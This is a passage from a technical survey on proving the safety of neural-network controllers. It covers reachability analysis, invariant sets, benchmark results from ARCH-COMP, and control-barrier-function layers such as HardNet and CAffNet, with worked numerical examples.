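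The trajectory level is the robustness of "always Ax + b ≥ 0" in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time. Robustness is the minimum over a time window for "always" and the maximum for "eventually". It is the minimum over requirements joined by "and" and the maximum over those joined by "or". The robustness of "reach the polytope G within ten seconds" is therefore the maximum, over those ten seconds, of the smallest slack among G's constraints.

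Deadlines raise the same difficulty as obstacles, because trajectories from different starting states may reach the goal at different times. To prove that a controller meets a deadline, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, find a single time at which every trajectory is in the goal. This method is sound, but it can reject a controller whose trajectories all reach the goal in time.

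Checking only the sampled times can also miss a violation between them. If a slack changes at a rate of at most L and the samples are Δ seconds apart, the slack can fall at most LΔ/2 below the lower of two neighbouring samples. For example, if the slack is a gap that changes by at most 2 metres per second, and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, the gap can fall at most 0.1 metres below the lower sample.

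### Forward reachability

The reachable set Xₜ contains every state that the closed loop can be in after t steps from a start set X₀. Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so analysts compute enclosures X̂ₜ that contain them:

1. Bound the controller's commands over X̂ₜ.
2. Put the states, commands and disturbances through the plant model, and enclose all the resulting next states in a set X̂ₜ₊₁.
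3. Find the lowest slack over X̂ₜ₊₁.
4. Repeat from X̂ₜ₊₁ until the end of the time horizon.

If the lowest slack is nonnegative at every step, every trajectory from X₀ is safe at those times. Real plants keep moving between commands, so many tools also enclose the continuous motion. They often do this with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

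Each enclosure may contain states that the system can't reach, and the next step includes them in its calculation, so the error can grow quickly. One cause is ignoring how the command depends on the state. Suppose x⁺ = x + 0.5u, the controller is u = −x, and x starts between −1 and 1. The next state is 0.5x, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the analyst bounds u separately, between −1 and 1, the calculation allows x = 1 with u = 1, which gives a next state of 1.5. After ten steps the computed upper limit is 57.7, while the true one is 0.001. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping u as a function of x.

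The other cause is the shape of the enclosure. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step. One step turns an upright square into a diamond, and the smallest upright square around that diamond is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight steps every point is back where it started, but the enclosing square is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect.

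### Tighter enclosures

Analysing several steps at once can prevent both errors. Eight rotations by 45 degrees return every point to where it started, so linear bounds on the final state in terms of the first are exact in this example. For nonlinear plants and controllers, each step still adds some error. Constructing the linear bounds also requires a range for every intermediate state. Akinwande and colleagues get these ranges from a first pass with boxes, so loose boxes also loosen the final result.

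Splitting the start set also reduces the errors. In the example with u = −x, using separate intervals for x and u extends the next range on each side by half the width of the starting interval. Halving the interval halves this error. However, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does with the number of network inputs.

Richer shapes are another remedy. A zonotope is the set of points

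c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ, with every ξ between −1 and 1.

To rotate a zonotope, the computer rotates the centre c and the vectors g, so it can represent the rotated square exactly. But disturbances and undecided neurons add more vectors, and tools occasionally have to merge some of them, which brings back some wrapping error. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the ξs, so they can represent curved sets that aren't convex.

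### Backward reachability

Backward reachability analysis computes which earlier states lead to the unsafe states. If the controller for the earlier system x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1u applies u = −1 whenever x is above 0.5, the states that exceed 1 after one step are those above 0.917. The threshold is 0.847 for two steps and 0.789 for three, and it continues to fall toward 0.5 without reaching it.

A backward reachable set gives engineers all the dangerous starting states, rather than telling them whether one set of starting states is safe. An enclosure of a backward reachable set may include harmless states, but it must include every dangerous one.

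Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute forward and backward reachable sets from the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is the first state and xₜ is the state at step t. Restricting x₁ to the start set gives the forward set, and restricting xₜ to the unsafe set gives the backward one. They store the pairs as hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1. These binary coefficients encode exactly whether each ReLU unit is on or off. To save time, the analyst can limit the number of binary coefficients and use a convex relaxation for the remaining units.

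### Branch and bound over whole trajectories

CLIPPER, a program by Akinwande and colleagues, applies the branch-and-bound methods of network verifiers to the closed loop. Those verifiers have linear bounds for a fixed list of simple operations, but the equations of a plant contain combinations such as v·cos θ, where v is speed and θ is heading. CLIPPER computes lower and upper bounds for such a function on a grid, and places one affine function below all the lower bounds and another above all the upper bounds. It tunes the slopes of these two functions, as α,β-CROWN does for its bounds on neurons.

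CLIPPER then copies the controller and the plant for each time step and joins the copies into one large graph. If the bounds are too loose, it can split on a neuron or a state variable, including one in the middle of the trajectory. Splitting on the speed at step 15, for example, tightens every bound at that step that depends on the speed. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate which split will help most. To save time, it first analyses one step at a time using boxes, and analyses several steps together only where this fails.

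The test problems came from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify dynamical systems. Akinwande and colleagues converted them to discrete time. They report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problems, but in four of these the requirement fails in discrete time, and the program only had to compute reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. The table gives the times in seconds for CLIPPER and three other tools:

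| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | not proved | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | not proved | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | 265 | not proved | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust controller | 106 | 7.4 | not proved | unsupported |
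| Quadrotor | not proved | not proved | not proved | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | not proved | not proved | unsupported |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns, which causes wrapping errors in CLIPPER's boxes but not in CORA's zonotopes.

They also tested splitting on later states. With 96 parts on each of two problems, this made the final enclosure's volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

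Converting the problems to discrete time may have put some tools at a disadvantage. CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, proved only one of the eight problems in this test. In the 2026 competition, which used the original continuous-time versions, it proved seven of them.

### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers. All the tools ran on the same hardware, and the organisers did not rank them. The table shows the main results, with times in seconds for successful proofs. A dash means the tool has no result for that benchmark.

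| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in a box | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not proved | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved | – |
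| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | – | not proved | – |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | smaller start set only | not proved | – | – |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also found violations in an airplane benchmark and in a second double-pendulum controller, each within seven seconds. CORA searches for a violation by simulation and then encloses that single run, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

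The tools' performance differed widely on the quadrotor. CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach cut the start set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a start set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify. The two navigation networks are the same size, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states rather than single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts for the standard network and 25 for the robust one, and CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust network.

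The pole on a cart was difficult for most tools. Its controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps over which errors can build up. CORA proved the requirement for a start set reduced to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its original volume.

No tool has solved the docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safe set, which is nonlinear because the spacecraft's speed limit rises with its distance from the target. But loose enclosures are at least part of the problem. CORA's enclosures grew out of control within the 40-second horizon, although simulated trajectories looked stable, and JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear requirement when the range of starting velocities was halved.

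The benchmarks and hardware were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts of the four tools hardly changed. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. The main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster after its developers reworked the software for Taylor models. Its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its time for the cart on a spring fell from 232 seconds to 66.

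All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The time horizons were also short, and the longest one any tool proved for a full start set was 20 seconds.

### Invariant sets

A trajectory that enters an invariant set never leaves it, and proving that a set is invariant requires examining only one step. Let x⁺ = F(x) be the closed loop and let S be a set of states. If F(x) is in S for every x in S, then a trajectory that starts in S is still in S after one step and, by induction, after every later step. Conversely, if F(x) is outside S for some x in S, the trajectory from that x leaves S in one step, so S is not invariant.

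For a polyhedron S = {x : Ax + b ≥ 0}, the next state is in S exactly when its safety level is nonnegative. Therefore S is invariant exactly when

inf s(F(x)) ≥ 0, taken over all x in S.

This infimum is the worst-case level r* of the function F, with S as both the set of permitted inputs and the safe set. Computing r* exactly or finding a certified lower bound on it can therefore prove invariance. If there are disturbances, the infimum is also taken over them.

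With u = −x, the system x⁺ = x + 0.5u maps each x in the interval |x| ≤ 1 to 0.5x. The next state's slacks in the constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≥ −1 are 1 − 0.5x and 1 + 0.5x. Both are at least 0.5 on the interval, so the interval is invariant. If a disturbance can shift the next state by up to 0.3, the minimum slack is 0.2 and the interval is still invariant. Bounding x and u separately would give a lower bound of −0.5 on the slack even without the disturbance, and the proof would fail.

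Often, no controller can make the safe set invariant. In the example with x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1u, no controller can make |x| ≤ 1 invariant, but u = −2x makes |x| ≤ 0.5 invariant and stays within the command limits on that set. A set is called control-invariant if some permitted controller can make it invariant. Engineers look for a control-invariant set that lies inside the safe set and contains all the starting states.

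*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes a function that measures how safe each state x can be made, defined as the highest trajectory level that any controller can achieve from x. For this plant over unlimited time, the value is 1 − |x| when |x| ≤ 0.5. When |x| > 0.5, the state eventually grows without limit, so the value is minus infinity.

### Testing and finding invariant polytopes

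Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, give an exact test of whether a polytope is invariant for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. For each face of the polytope, a mixed-integer program finds the state inside the polytope whose next state goes furthest in the direction of that face. The polytope is invariant if none of these next states crosses its face.

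Their example has two state variables, a polytope with ten faces and a network with ten hidden neurons. They added two layers that clip the command to its limits, then proved that the polytope is invariant. They also included six copies of the controller and plant in the program and showed that every trajectory reaches a small region around the target within six steps. The network is linear in that region, and by standard theory the state then converges to the target.

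If a polytope fails the test, the analyst can shrink it. One method starts with the safe set, removes every state that can't stay in the current set for another step, and repeats until the set stops changing. For x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1u, the set never stops changing, as the bound on x falls from 1 to 0.917, then to 0.847, and so on.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, avoid this by dividing the state space into finitely many boxes and representing every set as a union of boxes, so the procedure must stop. With intervals of width 0.1, the set in the example loses one interval at each end per round and after five rounds reaches |x| ≤ 0.5, which is exactly the largest control-invariant set. Coarser boxes can give a smaller set or none at all, but finer ones soon become too numerous, since dividing each of five state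 variables into 100 intervals gives ten billion boxes.

Engineers can also choose a polytope first and train the controller to make it invariant, but not every polytope can be made invariant. Suppose the state is a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, and the command u is a force, so that ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, point out that no controller can make the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 invariant. At the corner (1, 1), the position is at its limit and still increasing, and the force can't change the velocity instantly.

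Adding the constraint |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 removes that corner. In continuous time, a trajectory can leave only by crossing a face, so the engineers need to show that the motion never points outwards on any face. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂:

- On the face x₁ = 1, the new constraint gives x₂ ≤ 0, so the position isn't increasing.
- On the face x₂ = 1, it gives x₁ ≤ 0. Since x₁ is at least −1, the force is at most 2 − 3 = −1, and the velocity decreases.
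- On the face x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate x₂ + u = −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The opposite faces are mirror images, so the polytope is invariant.

For neural networks, Harapanahalli and Coogan compute certified bounds on the motion at every face. They penalise the network during training whenever a bound allows outward motion, and stop once no bound does. They first tried this on a segway with three state variables, allowing errors of up to 2% in each of its eleven physical parameters. The whole process took 150 seconds, most of it spent compiling the program, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method called FI-ODE. But FI-ODE's invariant set had about 100 times the volume. They suspect this is because FI-ODE adjusts the shape of the set during training, while their method keeps it fixed.

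The new method works for much larger systems. Training took 7 seconds for a platoon of four vehicles (eight state variables) and 17 minutes, plus 8 minutes of setup, for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). In this test, though, the network was trained only to keep the vehicles inside the polytope.

### Certificates from sampled trajectories

When a proof is too difficult, engineers can simulate trajectories from random starting states. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses this method to check safe sets that a neural network has estimated. Lin and Bansal draw N states from the set, simulate a trajectory from each, and count the k trajectories whose level is zero or less. The binomial condition for discarded samples then bounds the unsafe share of the set by ε.

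Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that must avoid one another, with nine state variables in total. An earlier method accepted only sets in which every sampled trajectory was safe. Lin and Bansal allowed a few failures, which let them certify a set with 45% more volume. The guaranteed safe share of the set fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, and the chance of a false certificate was 10⁻¹⁶.

Such a certificate doesn't guarantee safety from any particular state. The unsafe 0.026% could all lie in one small region where the cars often start. If the cars always start in a region that makes up 1% of the set, up to 2.6% of their trajectories could be unsafe. The certificate also doesn't cover what happens after the simulated time horizon.

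Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, need only observed pairs of a state and the next state, not a plant model or whole trajectories. Their certificate guarantees with high confidence that, from most of the safe set by volume, the system will stay in the set for one more step with high probability. They suggest applying the guarantee again at each step, but acknowledge that this can't ensure the safety of every trajectory.

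Almost every state in a safe set can be safe for one step even when none stays safe indefinitely. Suppose the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and the closed loop is x⁺ = x + 0.01. Only states above 0.99 leave in the next step, so 99.5% of the set is safe for one step. But every trajectory drifts into the remaining 0.5%, and all of them have left the safe set after 201 steps. Sampling trajectories would reveal this if the simulations were long enough.

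### The plant model

All the proofs about reachable and invariant sets assume that, for every state and command, the real system's next state is one the plant model allows. Certificates from simulated trajectories need an accurate simulator for the same reason.

An allowance for disturbances can also cover errors in the model. Suppose the real plant is x⁺ = x + gu instead of x⁺ = x + 0.5u. With u = −x and |x| ≤ 1, the next state differs from the model's by at most |g − 0.5|. The allowance of 0.3 therefore covers any g between 0.2 and 0.8 if there is no other disturbance. If g is 2.5, the next state is −1.5x, and every trajectory that starts away from zero grows without limit.

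The timing of control updates can change whether a system meets its requirement. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that this system meets its requirement. The immrax tool, which assumes that the command changes continuously, found a violation with the same network. Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time version also violates the requirement. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their results table but describe it as a proof in their text.

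The discrete-time versions use Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant during each step. This can noticeably change how a system behaves. For example, the undamped oscillator ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ has constant amplitude, but with Euler steps of 0.1 seconds, its amplitude grows by 64% in ten seconds.

The plant can also include people. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose from several accelerations that comply with an advisory. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft avoids the intruder if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a collision risk if the pilot always picks the worst permitted one.

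A proof also applies only to the equations the analyst enters. Karg and Lucia describe their example as a double integrator, in which the command is the acceleration of a moving object. But the matrix they print rotates the state by one radian per step, which is how an undamped oscillator behaves. If they used that matrix in the calculations, they proved that the controller is safe for an oscillator.

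Some methods, including those of Zhang and Xu and of Li, Wei and colleagues, replace the plant's equations with a neural network trained on data. To apply a proof about that network to the real plant, engineers need a bound on the network's prediction error, which they can treat as a disturbance. Test data give the error only at the tested points. Bounding it between those points requires a limit on how fast the error can change, and Wu and colleagues note that such limits are often unknown. Assuming a very large error bound may not work either. In the example with u = −x, the interval |x| ≤ 1 stops being invariant once the assumed bound exceeds 0.5.

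## Experiments with controllers built to satisfy the constraints

When a proof about a finished controller fails, engineers have to retrain the network and try again. Alternatively, they can correct every command before it reaches the plant, so that the command stays in a given polyhedron whatever the network computes. The proof is then about the correction and doesn't depend on the network's weights.

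### Why the allowed commands form a polyhedron

A barrier function h gives every state a number, which is nonnegative on the states where the engineers want to keep the system. Suppose the state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. By the chain rule,

ḣ = ∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + ∇h(x)ᵀg(x)u.

The engineers choose a number γ > 0 and require that h never fall faster than γh:

∇h(x)ᵀg(x)u + ∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

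If this condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0, so that set of states is invariant. At a given state, everything in the condition except the command u is known, so the condition is an affine constraint on u, even when h is nonlinear. Several barrier functions together with the actuator limits give A(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0, which defines a polyhedron of allowed commands that changes with the state.

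For a robot that drives straight at a wall d metres away, take h = d. At speed u, the distance shrinks at rate u, so the condition is γd − u ≥ 0, which limits the speed in proportion to the distance. With γ = 0.1 per second, the robot can drive at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it can close at most 63% of the gap in ten seconds. With γ = 10 per second and a top speed of 1 metre per second, the condition has no effect until the last 10 centimetres. Real controllers hold each command for some interval Δt, after which the distance is at least (1 − γΔt)d, so γ must not exceed 1/Δt.

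### Filters

A safety filter takes the network's proposed command v and finds the nearest allowed one:

minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to A(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. If v is already allowed, the filter returns v. With a single constraint aᵀu + b ≥ 0, the answer has a formula:

u = v + a·max{0, −(aᵀv + b)}/‖a‖².

Suppose the throttle-and-brake network outputs (0.9, 0.5) when the total is capped at 1.2. The slack is −0.2, a is (−1, −1) and ‖a‖² is 2, so the filter subtracts 0.1 from each value and returns (0.8, 0.4).

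Additional constraints can make this formula fail. If the brake must also be at least 0.45, (0.8, 0.4) is no longer allowed, and the nearest allowed command is (0.75, 0.45). With several constraints, finding the nearest allowed command generally takes a solver.

### Layers that meet the constraints by construction

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, put the correction into the network as a last layer and train the network with the layer in place. The layer computes

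u = v + A⁺ max{0, −(Av + b)}, with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹,

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, the new slacks are

Au + b = Av + b + max{0, −(Av + b)} = max{0, Av + b}.

Every negative slack becomes zero and the others don't change. In the example with the minimum brake of 0.45, the layer keeps the brake at 0.5 and returns (0.7, 0.5). This is allowed but further from the proposal than the filter's output.

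The inverse of AAᵀ exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than commands, though each row can have both a lower and an upper limit. The original pedal constraints have three rows (a lower limit on each pedal and the cap on the total) but only two commands. The layer can use a more general pseudoinverse instead, but it then turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.833, 0.433), which removes only two-thirds of the excess over the cap.

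Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove this restriction by trying subsets of the constraints. For every subset with no more rows than there are commands, the layer computes a candidate that aims to make those constraints hold with equality:

u = v − A⁺(Av + b) + (I − A⁺A)w.

Here A and b contain only the rows in the subset, and w is a second output of the network. The layer discards any candidate that violates another constraint and returns the remaining candidate nearest to v. If the polyhedron isn't empty, at least one candidate always remains, because some subset of independent rows defines a smallest face of the polyhedron (a corner, if it has corners), and the candidate for that subset lies on that face.

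The pedals have three single constraints and three pairs, which give six candidates. With w = 0, the layer returns (0.8, 0.4), like the filter. The last term of the formula lets the network move the command along a face. With w = (−0.2, 0.2), the layer returns (0.6, 0.6), which also reaches the cap. The output can jump when two candidates are equally near, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the system stays safe. If the controller switches rapidly between two allowed commands, their average is also allowed because the polyhedron is convex.

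### HardNet against a filter

Min and Azizan simulated a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot, that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles, each with its own barrier condition. The filter corrected a nominal controller that ignored the obstacles. The networks learned to minimise a cost over the whole trajectory. One had no constraints, another had a penalty for violations, and a third used DC3, an older method that reduces violations through a series of gradient steps.

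| Controller | Trajectory cost | Largest violation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-program filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 ms |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet's control cost was 45% lower than that of the filter, which stays close to the nominal command at each moment and can't plan ahead. HardNet took about six hours to train, while the filter needed no training. The reported violations are breaches of the barrier conditions, summed along the trajectory, so they don't necessarily mean collisions. In the plotted example, both DC3 and the network with the penalty appear to avoid the obstacles.

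### CAffNet with more constraints than commands

Zhao and colleagues also used a unicycle, controlled by a forward speed between −0.01 and 1 metre per second and a turn rate of up to 0.5 radians per second. It had to reach the origin while avoiding three polygonal obstacles, each with five or six sides. They used the smoothed maximum and buffer described by Molnar, so each obstacle gives one barrier condition. They trained on 300 random starting states, each facing the origin, and repeated the training with five random seeds. They list one starting state for testing.

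| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Constraints violated | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with penalty | 438,000 | 0.130 | 2.6% | 0.04 s |
| HardNet with penalty | 451,000 | 0.131 | 2.6% | 1.16 s |
| CAffNet | 862,000 | 0 | 0% | 1.56 s |

CAffNet had no constraint violations, as the theorem predicts. Testing from one starting state is enough to check that the program works, but it is weak evidence of how well the controllers drive. CAffNet's cost was nearly twice that of the other two controllers, but both of those collided with obstacles.

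HardNet's violations are consistent with Min and Azizan's theorem, because the test has 13 inequalities for two commands, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose more constraints than HardNet can handle. The difficulty is avoidable here. Turning on the spot doesn't change the robot's position, so the obstacle conditions limit only its speed. Nine of the 13 inequalities limit speed and the other four limit the turn rate. Keeping only the tightest of these limits would leave one interval for each command, which HardNet can enforce.

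The obstacle conditions can stop the robot but never make it turn, so the network has to learn to steer around obstacles itself. This may explain why the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal when the CAffNet layer was added to a network that had trained without it.

### A robot that can move in any direction

The comparison is more convincing in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The two commands are the robot's velocities in two directions, each at most 1 metre per second. The obstacle conditions now point in many directions, so they don't reduce to two intervals. The networks also learned how γ should vary with the state. The filters either kept γ fixed at 0.1 or 10 or, in an "optimal-decay" version, could adjust it at every step.

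| Controller | γ | Cost | Largest violation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.1 | 1,095 | 0 | 14.5 s |
| Optimal-decay filter | 0.1, adjustable | 574 | 0 | 13.3 s |
| Filter | 10 | 379 | 0 | 13.6 s |
| Optimal-decay filter | 10, adjustable | 379 | 0 | 14.0 s |
| Network with penalty | learned | 19,000,000 | 5.59 | 0.4 s |
| HardNet with penalty | learned | 502,000 | 1.13 | 7.0 s |
| CAffNet | learned | 226 | 0 | 11.3 s |

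Zhao and colleagues describe the cost as the mean squared difference from a nominal command to move straight toward the goal. With these speed limits, that mean can't exceed 8, so the reported values must include something more, such as sums over time and penalties.

With γ fixed at 0.1, only the robot with the optimal-decay filter reached the goal, which is 1 metre from the edge of the permitted area. If the constraint for that edge uses the same γ, a robot can reduce its distance from the edge by a factor of at most 2.7 in the ten-second run, so a robot that starts more than 2.7 metres from the edge can't reach the goal in time, even with no obstacles.

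CAffNet's cost was 40% below the best filter's, with a standard deviation of 95 across five training runs. However, CAffNet differed from the filters in both its layer and its learned γ, and the table can't separate their effects. With γ fixed at 10, every method reached the goal, and again only the plain network and HardNet broke constraints. Zhao and colleagues also say that a network with a filter added afterwards got stuck more often than CAffNet, but they give no counts.

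The paper also introduces CAffNet-Lite, a faster version that tries only single constraints and subsets of the largest size. With two commands, as here, those are the only sizes, so its results matched CAffNet's, as they should. The two versions differed on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with three commands (acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate), which had to stay out of forbidden airspace for 300 seconds. Both met every constraint. CAffNet-Lite trained and ran faster, but its average cost was higher after the same number of training rounds. This test did not compare either version with a filter or a plain network.

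### When no command is allowed

Both CAffNet papers assume that the polyhedron of allowed commands is never empty. The two robot experiments are weak tests of this assumption, because those robots can stop instantly. A command of zero keeps h constant, so it is allowed whenever h and γ are nonnegative.

A car can't do this. Suppose it is d metres from a wall, approaching at speed v, and the command u is its acceleration. The distance doesn't respond to u immediately, so engineers apply the barrier condition twice. They first set a speed limit, h₁ = γ₁d − v ≥ 0, and then require that h₁ not fall faster than γ₂h₁:

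−u − γ₁v + γ₂h₁ ≥ 0.

With γ₁ = 2, a car 1 metre from the wall may travel at 2 metres per second. At that speed h₁ = 0, so the condition requires u ≤ −4. If the brakes can only reach u = −1, no command is allowed, whatever the value of γ₂, and the car cannot avoid the wall because it needs 2 metres to stop. A smaller γ₁ fixes this but makes the controller more cautious. If the wall is never more than 2 metres away, γ₁ = 0.7 always leaves an allowed command. However, it limits the car to 0.7 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, although the brakes could stop it in that distance from 1.4 metres per second.

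*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls constraints compatible at a state if some command u satisfies them all. A short proof that constraints are incompatible is to multiply them by nonnegative numbers and add them so that u cancels and a false inequality remains. For example, adding −u − 4 ≥ 0 and u + 1 ≥ 0 gives −3 ≥ 0.

Engineers can sometimes rule this out before deployment. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, consider linear plants with affine safety limits, for which the states with at least one allowed command form a polyhedron. When the constraints fall into groups that each limit one independent combination of the commands, comparing the lower limits with the upper ones gives the polyhedron's inequalities. A linear program can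 then check that the polyhedron contains a whole region of states while also choosing final rates such as γ₂. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give conditions under which checking the corners of a region is enough. For a linear plant with affine limits, a weighted average of the commands allowed at the corners is allowed at the same weighted average of the corners.

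Another option is to check, while the system runs, how close the set of allowed accelerations is to becoming empty. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) computes this margin at each step, predicts it one step ahead, and uses the prediction to choose the command it passes to the filter.

### Whether the barrier function and the model are right

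A barrier function is valid if every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted command that satisfies the barrier condition. Finding a valid one means finding a control-invariant set, so enforcement still requires the hard part of a closed-loop proof, but engineers can do this part once for the plant and then use any network.

An invalid barrier function can make an unsafe controller appear safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* tests safety filters on a simulated car on a race track. When the filter used a barrier function that accounted for the track boundary but not the limits on acceleration, the car collided in 32 of 100 runs. When the filter used a numerically computed safe set that accounted for those limits, the car never collided. The paper notes that networks with built-in constraints help only if someone has already verified that the constraints guarantee safety.

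The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. Suppose an unmodelled drift pushes the wall-approaching robot forward at w metres per second. If the robot drives at the maximum allowed speed, γd, it comes to rest w/γ metres beyond the limit. A drift of 0.05 metres per second gives an overshoot of 0.5 metres with γ = 0.1 and 5 millimetres with γ = 10. If the sensor overestimates the distance by e metres, the overshoot is e metres for any γ. Engineers can cover both errors with an allowance if they can bound them, as in a closed-loop proof.

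*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) addresses the model error with a different kind of filter. At each step, the filter plans a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one. All the predicted states must be safe, and the last ones must lie in a set where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The model is a group of neural networks, and the plan must stay where their predictions largely agree. The safety guarantee assumes that the model has negligible bias there and never underestimates the noise. The paper reports improved safety, but its experiments used a simplified version of the method, so they don't test the full guarantee.

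A corrected command usually lies on the boundary of the polyhedron, so engineers also need to subtract a small margin from b(x) to keep rounding errors from pushing the command outside.

### The cost of correcting every command

A proof before deployment may take seconds or minutes, as CLIPPER's did, but it is done only once and doesn't slow the network. Enforcing the constraints during operation takes time at every step. CAffNet's controller takes about 10 milliseconds per command if the run times for its two robot tests each cover a single run, as the single starting state in the first test suggests. That is easily fast enough for the unicycle, which had 100 milliseconds between commands. The second robot had only 10, so neither CAffNet, at 11.3 milliseconds, nor the filters, at 13 to 14, would quite have kept up on that hardware.

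The computation CAffNet needs also grows quickly with the number of commands. The unicycle's 13 inequalities and two commands give 91 subsets. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to solve optimisation problems with five outputs and 11 inequalities, which give 1,023 subsets, or 473 for the Lite version. A set of 1,000 problems took 1.30 seconds with the full version, 0.71 with the Lite version and 25.7 with a conventional solver. With 30 commands and 60 inequalities, both versions would have more than 10¹⁷ subsets, although a quadratic program of that size is still routine to solve.

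Enforcement works for networks that are too large to verify, and its guarantee still holds after the network is retrained, while a proof about particular weights applies only to those weights. Engineers can also combine enforcement with verification. If a certified lower bound shows that the network's own commands satisfy A(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0 throughout a region of states, the filter would never change a command there, so the controller can skip it.

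## Case studies in vehicles, aircraft and other systems

A safety proof depends on the inequalities that define "safe", the inputs or starting states it covers, and the model of everything outside the controller. These choices differ a lot across the systems that researchers have studied:

| System | Requirement | Inputs or starting states | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Acceleration between −3 and 1 m/s², and no speeding up when too close | Speeds up to 50 m/s, gaps up to 150 m | No |
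| Car on a straight road | Whole outline within 2.5 m of the centre line | The car's current state, with error margins | No |
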